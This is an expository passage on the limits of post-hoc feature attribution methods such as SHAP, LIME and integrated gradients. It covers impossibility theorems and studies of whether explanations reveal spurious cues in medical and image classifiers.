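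Methods also disagree when features interact. In the toy lender's model, 0.2 + 0.6 × I × D, income and debt affect the score only together, so methods divide the credit between them differently. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree. Among applicants with low debt, for example, the formula is just 0.2 + 0.6 × I, and a high income adds 0.6 by any of these methods. Splitting the applicants by debt doesn't settle whether to remove features interventionally or conditionally, because postcode may still match income within each group.

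Agreement can also mislead. In the sin(πx) example, integrated gradients also gives x a value of zero, so four methods agree. They are right that the output equals the baseline output, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores x. Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same explanation when they use the same noise. With independent noise of standard deviation σ, the weight of feature i under both methods is

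cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input and cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. Their agreement therefore provides no independent confirmation. If the noisy copies are off-data inputs, both methods summarise the same unreliable outputs.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much explainers disagree about a model by changing how they train it. If this training makes the model closer to a weighted sum of its inputs, the explanations may agree for a good reason, but agreement alone doesn't show that they are faithful.

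Explanations of the same prediction can also differ because they come from different models rather than different methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 20 data sets. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of the pairs, and all three differed in 8.0%. Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model.

### Averaging explanations

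Averaging repeated runs reduces random error, but it can't correct an error that all the runs share, such as one caused by an unsuitable baseline. If an analyst runs KernelSHAP ten times with the same settings and independent samples, the average has about a third of the noise of one run. A single run with ten times as many samples would have much the same effect.

Researchers also average explanations from different methods. *MESD* (2026), which measures whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, combines methods such as SHAP and LIME to make the result more stable. It rescales each explanation so that its absolute values add up to 1, then takes a weighted average.

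This procedure can produce a ranking that depends on the rescaling. For the applicant with savings of 0.9, the two kinds of explanation combine as follows:

| | Savings | Income | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | 0.20 | 0.50 | Income |
| KernelSHAP | 0.99 | 0.50 | Savings |
| Average of the original values | 0.595 | 0.500 | Savings |
| Average after rescaling | 0.475 | 0.525 | Income |

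Neither average measures the effect of saving slightly more or of losing all savings. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, makes the same objection and calls such a ranking "an artefact of the normalisation". When methods agree on which features are important but not on their order, it recommends reporting those features with equal weight instead of ranking them.

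Combining sets avoids the false precision of an averaged ranking, but the analyst still has to choose whether to keep every feature that any method selects or only those that all methods select. If postcode always matches income in the toy lender's records, conditional Shapley values give credit to postcode and interventional values don't. The choice of rule would then determine whether postcode is included, without any new evidence about the model.

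Weighting the methods doesn't remove the difficulty either. The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes AGREE, which weights attributions by the explainers' confidence, and PASTA, which aligns explanations with human preferences. Confidence weights may help with noisy estimates, but a method can estimate the wrong quantity precisely. Human preferences measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. An analyst could weight methods by their scores on faithfulness tests, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that the many available metrics still leave users unsure how to choose.

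Another approach combines explanations of several models. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), the combined explanation of three models was about as robust to small changes in the input as the three separate explanations were on average, and so less robust than the best of them. A combined explanation may show which features several models have in common, but a rejected applicant needs an explanation of the model that made the decision.

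## What can an exactly computed attribution fail to tell?

Averaging repeated runs brings an attribution closer to its exact value, but the exact value may still not answer the user's question. A model with a single input shows this, with no sampling error, interactions or correlated features to blame:

f(x) = 0.8x² − x

Take the input x = 1, where the output is −0.2, and a baseline of inputs with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The average output over the baseline is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.48. Since x is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be the output minus this average:

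−0.2 − 0.48 = −0.68

The slope of f is 1.6x − 1, which is +0.6 at x = 1, so increasing x would raise the output even though x has a negative attribution. Someone who saw the attribution of −0.68 and lowered x to raise the output would at first push the output below its current value of −0.2. It would not return to −0.2 until x had fallen to 0.25.

The output is 0.68 below the average, so the attribution is correct, but it answers a different question. Every complete method with this baseline returns the same number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that completeness is a theorem about a method, not a hypothesis about a particular model or data set. Completeness therefore provides no evidence about how a particular model responds to a change.

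Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, calculated how often the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at x = 1 for models of the form axⁿ − x. They drew a from a standard normal distribution and used a baseline in which x averages 0 and xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1. The signs conflicted for more than a quarter of the models but fewer than half. For example, if n = 2 and x² averages 0.6, the signs conflict whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

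### Explanation as a hypothesis test

In the main part of their paper, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues treat an attribution as evidence in a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves slightly from its current value. There are two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income and that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and chooses between the hypotheses. Two probabilities measure how well this works:

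- Specificity is the probability that the user accepts the first hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true.

Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, while one who always answers "falls" gets 0 and 1. The theorem is that for every method that is complete and linear,

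specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so no way of reading the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP with interventional removal are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal but didn't prove one.

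The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous, or at least takes more than a few values, and that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user asks about. A single training example outside the range is enough. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Large enough neural networks of a standard type can compute all such functions. Linear models can't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

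### Four lenders with two attributions

A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, the applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline consists of two people, one earning £20,000 and the other £40,000. The table gives the scores under four possible models, each linear between the listed incomes.

| Model | £20,000 | £29,000 | £30,000 | £31,000 | £40,000 | Attribution of income |
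|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.3 |

An extra £1,000 would raise the applicant's score by 0.1 under models A and C, and lower it by 0.1 under B and D. The attribution is the applicant's score of 0.5 minus the average score of the two people in the baseline, so it is the same for A as for B, and the same for C as for D.

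A user who sees an attribution of 0 has to respond to A and B in the same way. If the user answers "rises" with probability q, the answer is right with probability q under A and 1 − q under B. These add up to 1, so the worst-case probabilities over all models can't add up to more than 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result in the same way, by bending the lines outside the range to combine any local behaviour with any attribution. Models with the same local behaviour can also have different attributions, as A and C do despite behaving identically between £29,000 and £31,000.

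Vanilla gradients would distinguish A from B, because the slope at £30,000 is positive for one and negative for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a user can answer such questions reliably from the slope if the change is small enough, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients can fail however small it is. But in their proof, how small the change must be depends on the model, and a user can't work that out from the slope alone.

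Unlike in Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, the failure here is in the very neighbourhood the user asked about.

### Does a value near zero mean no effect?

Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility criteria of cancer trials, the rules on who may take part. The output was the hazard ratio for overall survival, which compares the death rates of two groups of patients. Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion "had no effect on the hazard ratio".

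That inference fails if opposite effects cancel, as in Huang and Marques-Silva's counterexamples. Suppose there are two criteria, with these invented results:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| First only | 0.70 |
| Second only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Adding the first criterion to a trial with no criteria lowers the ratio by 0.10, and adding it to a trial that already has the second raises the ratio by 0.10, so its Shapley value is zero. But dropping it from a trial that has both would lower the ratio from 0.80 to 0.70.

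Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their theorem that inferences like Liu and colleagues' need not be more reliable than guessing. The theorem doesn't cover a criterion that a trial either applies or omits, because it requires features with more than a few possible values, but the cancellation alone makes the inference unsafe. That doesn't mean any of the trial conclusions were wrong. Recomputing the hazard ratio without a criterion would determine whether the conclusion about that criterion was right.

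### Tests on trained networks

The theorem allows any model in a rich set, even a contrived one, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data. They used five tabular data sets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria, and abalone age) and three image data sets (handwritten digits, clothing, and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10). For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples.

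To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network at 20 evenly spaced values. They then compared the attributions with the answers to two questions:

- Recourse: is the output higher on average when the feature increases than when it decreases?
- Spurious features: does moving the feature change the output much more than usual? The cut-off was the top fifth of the variation they measured on 100 other examples.

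The recourse test predicted "higher" if the attribution exceeded a threshold, and the spurious-feature test compared the attribution's absolute value with a threshold. Both tests ran with 40 different thresholds, so the results don't depend on one unlucky choice.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular tasks, but no better in many other cases. On images, every method was close to chance. The results were similar whether the features moved by 1% or 50% of their range. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the tabular networks may have been quite simple, which would make the slope at a point a good guide to the model's behaviour around it.

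LIME's success in these tests doesn't carry over to the standard software. Bilodeau and colleagues drew LIME's copies from a bell curve centred on the input and fitted a linear model to the actual feature values. For tables, the software compares quartiles by default, so its coefficients measure the effect of broader changes in a feature.

The image results are also hard to interpret. The questions concerned single pixels, and few people want to know what happens when one pixel becomes slightly darker. The SHAP software also estimated its values for images by blocking out groups of pixels, so its values for individual pixels were unlikely to be right. The tabular results are stronger evidence against using SHAP values to decide which way to change a feature, but they don't show that the values were wrong as comparisons with the average.

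### Recourse at a turning point

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved in *Attribution-based explanations that provide recourse cannot be robust* (2022) that attributions which change continuously with the input can fail to provide recourse, meaning guidance for people who want to change a decision. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, this happens at inputs where the right direction of change switches.

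For example, suppose a bank approves loans below £10,000 under one scheme and above £20,000 under another, and rejects everything in between. Someone who asked for £14,900 should ask for less, because £10,000 is the nearer limit, while someone who asked for £15,100 should ask for more. If a negative attribution means "ask for less" and a positive one means "ask for more", an attribution that changes smoothly with the amount must be zero somewhere between these two requests. An applicant who asked for that amount gets no direction, although asking for either enough less or enough more would work.

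A method can avoid this by jumping from negative to positive, but then it gives two nearly identical applicants opposite advice and would score worse on a stability test. The result is narrower than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which applies at any input if the set of possible models is rich enough.

### Which models does an explanation rule out?

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what an explanation tells users beyond the prediction they already have. They assume the explanation is computed exactly, so better sampling can't remove the limits they prove.

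The definition starts with the set of models the user considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. Learning the prediction f(x₀) for an applicant x₀ narrows this set to the models that give x₀ the same output. Learning the explanation narrows it further to those that also have the same explanation at x₀. The explanation is informative if this second step reduces the complexity of the set.

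They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can match random labels, a quantity called Rademacher complexity:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the data.
2. Label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin.
3. Find the model g in the set with the highest average of label × g(input).
4. Repeat and average the results.

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with a single model has a complexity of 0, because a fixed model matches random labels only by chance.

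This definition excludes f(x₀) itself as an explanation, though many definitions of faithfulness would accept it. A lender could tell an applicant, "You scored 0.2 because the model gave you 0.2." The statement is accurate, depends on the model and applies to this applicant, but it rules out no model that the prediction hadn't already ruled out. A plausible story that the lender invents without running the model also rules out no further models.

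Ruling out a few models isn't enough either. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its slope is zero everywhere except exactly on a split. An explanation that reports a zero slope rules out only the trees that split exactly at the applicant's values, so the set of possible trees remains just as complex.

### Deep and shallow trees

Unlike slopes, SHAP values depend on the model's outputs for inputs far from the applicant. But with interventional removal, each of those inputs shares at least one feature value with the applicant, except the ones used to calculate the average output. If the features are income and debt, the inputs with the applicant's exact income form a line on a chart, and those with the applicant's exact debt form another. The SHAP values depend only on the outputs along these two lines and on the average output.

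If features are continuous, almost nobody else lies exactly on the cross. A tree of unlimited depth can produce the required outputs there and any outputs at all for a sample of other people, using leaves too small to touch the cross. It can then adjust its outputs elsewhere to produce the required average. The set of possible trees can therefore match random labels as well as before, so Günther and colleagues conclude that SHAP values are uninformative over the set of all decision trees. (The argument fails if the average is the highest or lowest output allowed, because the tree must then be constant.)

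The result doesn't depend on interactions between features. Günther and colleagues also proved it for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. Even then, we can know exactly how much an income of £30,000 contributes without knowing what £30,001 would contribute.

If a model's trees are shallow, its SHAP values do rule out some behaviour at other inputs. Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outputs between −1 and 1. At 0.2 the output is 1 and the SHAP value is 0.5, so the average output is 0.5. A tree with one split has only two leaves, so the leaf that doesn't contain 0.2 must bring the average down from 1 to 0.5. If that leaf's output is −1, it must cover the top quarter of the range, from 0.75 to 1. The output at 0.6 therefore can't be −1, and by the same calculation it can't be below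 −0.25. A deep tree could output −1 in a tiny leaf around 0.6 and keep the average at 0.5 with its other leaves.

Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for other explanations:

| Explanation | Uninformative over | Informative over |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the input | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP values | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
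| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

Anchors and counterfactuals, the two explanations that work without a simple model, both show the decision for a whole region. An anchor shows it for practically everyone who satisfies the anchor's rule, and the nearest counterfactual shows it for everyone closer to the applicant than that counterfactual. In practice, software usually can't guarantee that it has found the nearest one.

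### Adding a guarantee

A slope becomes useful if the user also knows how quickly it can change. Suppose the slope changes by at most β for each unit that x moves. If x increases by h from a point with slope s, the output rises by at least

s × h − β × h² / 2

For the model at the start of this section, s = 0.6 at x = 1 and β = 1.6, so any increase in x of less than 0.75 is certain to raise the output. An increase of 0.1 raises it by at least 0.052 (the actual rise is 0.068). Without a limit on β, knowing the slope guarantees nothing about the effect of a change of any given size, however small.

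The slope at a point can mislead about larger changes even when the model's steepness is limited and the model is nearly a straight line. The function x + 0.01 × sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, yet its slope varies between −9 and +11. At a point where the slope is −9, a user would expect the output to fall sharply as x increases, but over any sizeable distance it rises. LIME with a wide enough neighbourhood would average out these ripples, so the objection applies to slopes at a point, not to every method that fits a line.

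The guarantee only has to cover the region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues proved that slopes are informative if the provider also states a distance from the applicant within which the slope changes only slowly. The model's steepness must still be limited, but outside that region the model can be as complicated as the provider likes.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) base a practical proposal on this in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. In their example, a bank rejects a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to do this over two years, by which time she will be 34 and earning $55,000. She assumes that the advice will still hold when her age and income have changed, and that a balance above $14,000 will work as well as exactly $14,000. If the bank's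 model is a random forest, either assumption can be false.

An explanation card adds the missing conditions. One card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credit make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. To write the card, the provider has to find a range of values for each feature within which the advice holds.

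For SHAP, the cards show several explanations with information about their stability, and help the reader judge whether the values are relevant to the prediction. This relevance check works only if the model has no strong interactions. Much of the same team wrote both papers, so the second develops the first but doesn't independently confirm it.

### How far do the theorems reach?

Both sets of theorems concern what a user who knows little else about the model cannot conclude from an explanation. But trained models are not arbitrary, and a developer may know a lot about how a particular network behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the training data or the learning algorithm could make attributions more useful in practice. Their experiments found little sign of this for SHAP, but they used small networks and only tested questions about changes to a single feature.

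Günther and colleagues' definition has a different weakness because it only sorts explanations into informative and uninformative. Any tree that a computer can store has a limited depth, so SHAP values are in principle informative about it if the user knows that limit. But the proof for trees of depth K uses at least 2ᴷ sample points, which is more than a billion for a depth of 30. An explanation that reduces complexity only at that scale is unlikely to help anyone. Günther and colleagues recognise that a yes-or-no definition can't show how simple a model must be for its explanations to be useful, and leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

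They also overstate their conclusion when they write that without guarantees one can't deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations. Even for a deep tree, a prediction and its SHAP values reveal the exact average output, which is enough for someone who only wants to know how a score compares with the average. The theorem does rule out using the SHAP values to predict scores for other people or after a change.

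Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision. They answer that all practical methods calculate their explanations from the model's behaviour at other inputs, so an explanation necessarily rules out some possibilities for that behaviour. They also want to judge methods as a whole, which requires comparing explanations of different inputs. Users care about other inputs too, since an applicant who asks why a lender rejected them usually wants to know what would have led to approval.

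Several explanations can reveal what a single one can't. In the table of four lenders, the attribution at £30,000 is 0 for both A and B. At £31,000 it is +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, so comparing each lender's two attributions shows which way its score moves. But both attributions subtract the same average, so their difference is just the difference between two scores, which the user could have got by running the model twice. Günther and colleagues state that their negative results extend to any number of explanations, since a set of individually uninformative explanations is still uninformative. A deep tree can behave differently between any two inputs the user has had explained. Günther and colleagues expect the number of explanations to matter for simpler models, for example when someone wants to establish whether a model uses a discriminatory feature.

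### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model. For example, to find out whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, an analyst can run the model with the higher income and compare the two scores. This gives an exact answer for that change without an attribution.

A broader question needs more runs. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model responds to a feature anywhere within a range of 5%, and counts a change of 1% in the output as a response. Assume that the output never changes faster than the feature does. The analyst tries n random values in the range and reports a response if any of them changes the output. This never produces a false alarm, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it detects a real response with a probability of

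1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

Five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. For ten features that may all change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the probability for a single run falls from 0.4 to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate of over 90% then takes roughly 20,000 runs, and their formula gives about 22,000. For 20 features, it gives about 200 million.

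The worst case takes even more runs than these figures suggest, because the formula assumes that the region where the model responds lies wholly inside the range being searched. If the model responds only when all ten features are at the ends of their ranges, the random values have to hit a region about a thousand times smaller, and the analyst needs about 22 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, however the analyst chooses the queries, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features, unless the analyst knows more about the model's structure.

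Querying the model directly therefore takes little computation for a specific question about one or two features, but is impractical for an open-ended search through many. It also requires access to the model, which a rejected applicant rarely has.

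## Do explanations reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue?

Querying a model directly works well if the analyst already suspects a particular feature. Many people hope that explanations will also expose faults nobody suspects, especially reliance on spurious cues, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but have no meaningful connection to it. Suppose most of the severe arthritis cases in a data set come from one hospital, which prints its mark on every X-ray. A model can learn to diagnose severe arthritis from the mark and then fail on X-rays from other hospitals.

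Such cues are common in medicine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the hospital that took a chest X-ray, the make of an MRI scanner, surgical ink in photographs of skin, and chest drains, which doctors insert to treat some of the conditions a model is supposed to find. Senior radiologists surveyed in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) named bias in the data and training as a primary concern.

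### Wolves in the snow

The best-known evidence that explanations help comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

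Researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten predictions from a classifier that told wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on photographs of a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

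| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw an explanation, and the two mistakes were already evidence for it. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change.

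The newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers is better evidence, because nobody had planted that cue. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with a version trained after they had removed many of the misleading words. On web pages about Christianity and atheism, the original was right 57.3% of the time and the cleaned version 69.0%. On the newsgroup test data, the original scored higher, 94.0% to 88.6%, so an analyst who went by test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. Crowd workers with no machine learning expertise were good at picking the better classifier from explanations of six posts. Other workers improved the original classifier by marking irrelevant words for deletion, each spending less than four minutes a round.

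A reader can easily see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. An explanation of an image is harder to use because it only marks an area, and the viewer must work out what about that area matters.

### A watermark on the horses

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a similar discovery in images. They explained a classifier of horses and cars with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through a network to score each pixel. The resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than the other.

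In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a map shows that the model uses the watermark. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. The table gives the probability that a network scores a random dog above a random cat, where 0.5 is chance.

| Watermark in the training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark equally common | Tested without watermark |
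|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| On none | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned to use the watermark, since their scores fall when it stops predicting the answer. Clark and colleagues then tested all the networks with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. When a test image had the watermark, the methods gave that area about twice the average importance, whichever images the network had learned from. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the network had learned from the top row's images or the middle row's explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network, also picked out the watermark.

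Some of this highlighting may be correct. The networks in the bottom row did worse on watermarked images, so the watermark affected their outputs even though they had never seen it in training. A network in the middle row might use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the image. But a viewer who sees the watermark highlighted can't tell these cases from harmful reliance on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues may well have been right about the horses, but the map would probably have looked much the same if they had been wrong. The watermark study didn't test LIME or KernelSHAP, which hide whole regions of the image.

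### Planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't know the cue. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. In each case, they added a cue to the training images of one class, which for bone age was children just before puberty. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

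To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they calculated a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had put in other classes, added the cue, and measured how often the network switched to the cue's class. If adding the tag to 100 X-rays changes 90 of the answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They counted a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

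The researchers tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution: four methods based on gradients, which produce a map of important pixels.
- Concept activation: the user supplies example images of a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", and the method measures how sensitive a class's score is to that concept inside the network.
- Training-point ranking: the method estimates which training images most affected the network's result on a test image.

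For feature attribution, they compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for bone age:

| Attribution method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, normal network | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
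| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps mark the tag when the network relies on it, but they also mark it to a lesser extent when the network doesn't. For dog breeds, the vanilla gradients of normal networks matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of networks that relied on the tag (0.71). The blur result is less certain than it looks in the table, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

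Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the faulty and normal networks. Training-point ranking returned more images with the cue when the test image also had it, so the user had to choose a test image that contained the cue.

### What 200 people noticed

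Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious cues and left the others to find them. The table gives median ratings.

| Participants saw | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Relies on cue, not told | Relies on cue, told |
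|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only participants who rejected the faulty model were those who knew about possible cues and saw concept scores. The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who didn't know the cue.

SmoothGrad maps and concept scores did help slightly. Among participants who hadn't heard about cues, they lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. These explanations seem to have made people doubt the faulty model, though not enough to reject it. Showing influential training images lowered both models' ratings equally, which suggests general distrust.

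### Knowing what to look for

The husky experiment made detection easy in several ways. Snow covers a large part of the picture, and everyone recognises it and knows that it isn't part of a wolf. The ten photographs included the cue, and the researchers asked directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Someone who inspects a medical model may have none of these advantages.

To confirm that a model relies on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining images that contain the cue and asking about the class that the cue predicts. Only someone who already suspects the cue can follow this advice. If a mark appears on 1% of X-rays, for example, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 randomly chosen X-rays has it.

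Summarising many explanations can help reveal rare cues. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the importance of named parts of the image, such as "sky" or "road", over a whole data set. It reports that the resulting tables show cues that appear in only a small fraction of images. But a cue has to correspond to one of the named parts to be found this way.

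Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that explanations contain more information than people notice. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained a classifier to predict a network's group from an explanation, and tested it on unseen networks. On simple computer-generated shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even when the explained image didn't contain the cue.

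This is consistent with the user study, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled explanations of networks with the same cue, which gave it information that the uninformed participants lacked. Cardozo and colleagues also say that people often can't perceive the differences it used. Their criticism of the earlier similarity scores is stronger, because in one of their tests an attribution map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure of whether a map marks the cue, where a perfect map scored 1. But Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between their own random images, so the problem may be worst on very simple pictures.

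### Cues that aren't in any one place

A map that attributes a prediction to image regions can show where a cue is but not what it is. If a network relies on a blurred background, even the best possible map marks the background, and the viewer may think the network is responding to an object there. If it relies on overall brightness, which affects every pixel, no region stands out, as with the sepia photographs.

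Clark and colleagues tested brightness as a cue with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, darkening half the animals and brightening half the vehicles. Networks trained on these images scored 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the answer. The researchers stored lightness as a separate feature of each pixel so that the attribution methods could measure its importance directly. Even so, for four of the five methods, the importance they assigned to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, and hardly at all on whether the network had learned to use brightness.

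Cues in real medical images can be just as hard to see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from several types of medical image, although human experts could see no sign of race in them.

### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

Even if a doctor can't name the cue, a strange-looking map might still be a sign that a prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* with two networks trained on X-rays from one American hospital. They applied the networks to X-rays from that hospital, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms.

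For each finding, the researchers measured how strongly the maps from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM were concentrated on the chest. Grad-CAM builds a heat map from a network's internal layers. If plausible maps accompany correct findings, this concentration should be higher for correct findings than for false alarms. At the original hospital, Grad-CAM's concentration was higher for a correct finding than for a false alarm 48% of the time for one network and 52% for the other, which is close to chance. The networks' confidence was higher for the correct finding 65% and 66% of the time. Adding concentration to a detector based on confidence improved this figure by at most about one percentage point.

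For one of the networks, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the original hospital, after adjusting for confidence, but with fewer in Hanoi. A detector that used the map and was calibrated at the original hospital therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that used only confidence.

The study provides limited evidence about spurious cues. Its measure checks only whether the map falls on the chest, so a model that relies on a chest drain would look plausible. The study also involved no human readers, who might notice things that a single number does not measure. Chapagai and colleagues do cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations failed to offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

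### Changing the cue instead

Adebayo and colleagues knew which networks relied on the planted tag because they had added it to inputs and counted how many answers changed. This tests reliance on a cue more directly than any explanation does. Anyone who suspects that a model relies on a hospital mark can run the same test, or cover the mark where it already appears. The spurious score counts only changed decisions, so it also helps to record how far the predicted probability moves.

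Adding a disease to an X-ray is harder than adding a mark. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator that edits a real X-ray to match a written description. They added one finding to each of a set of X-rays that showed no disease, then measured how four existing diagnostic models' predictions of other findings changed. All four models appeared to use one disease as a cue for others. Even in the model that did this least, adding a lung mass raised the predictions of other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles.

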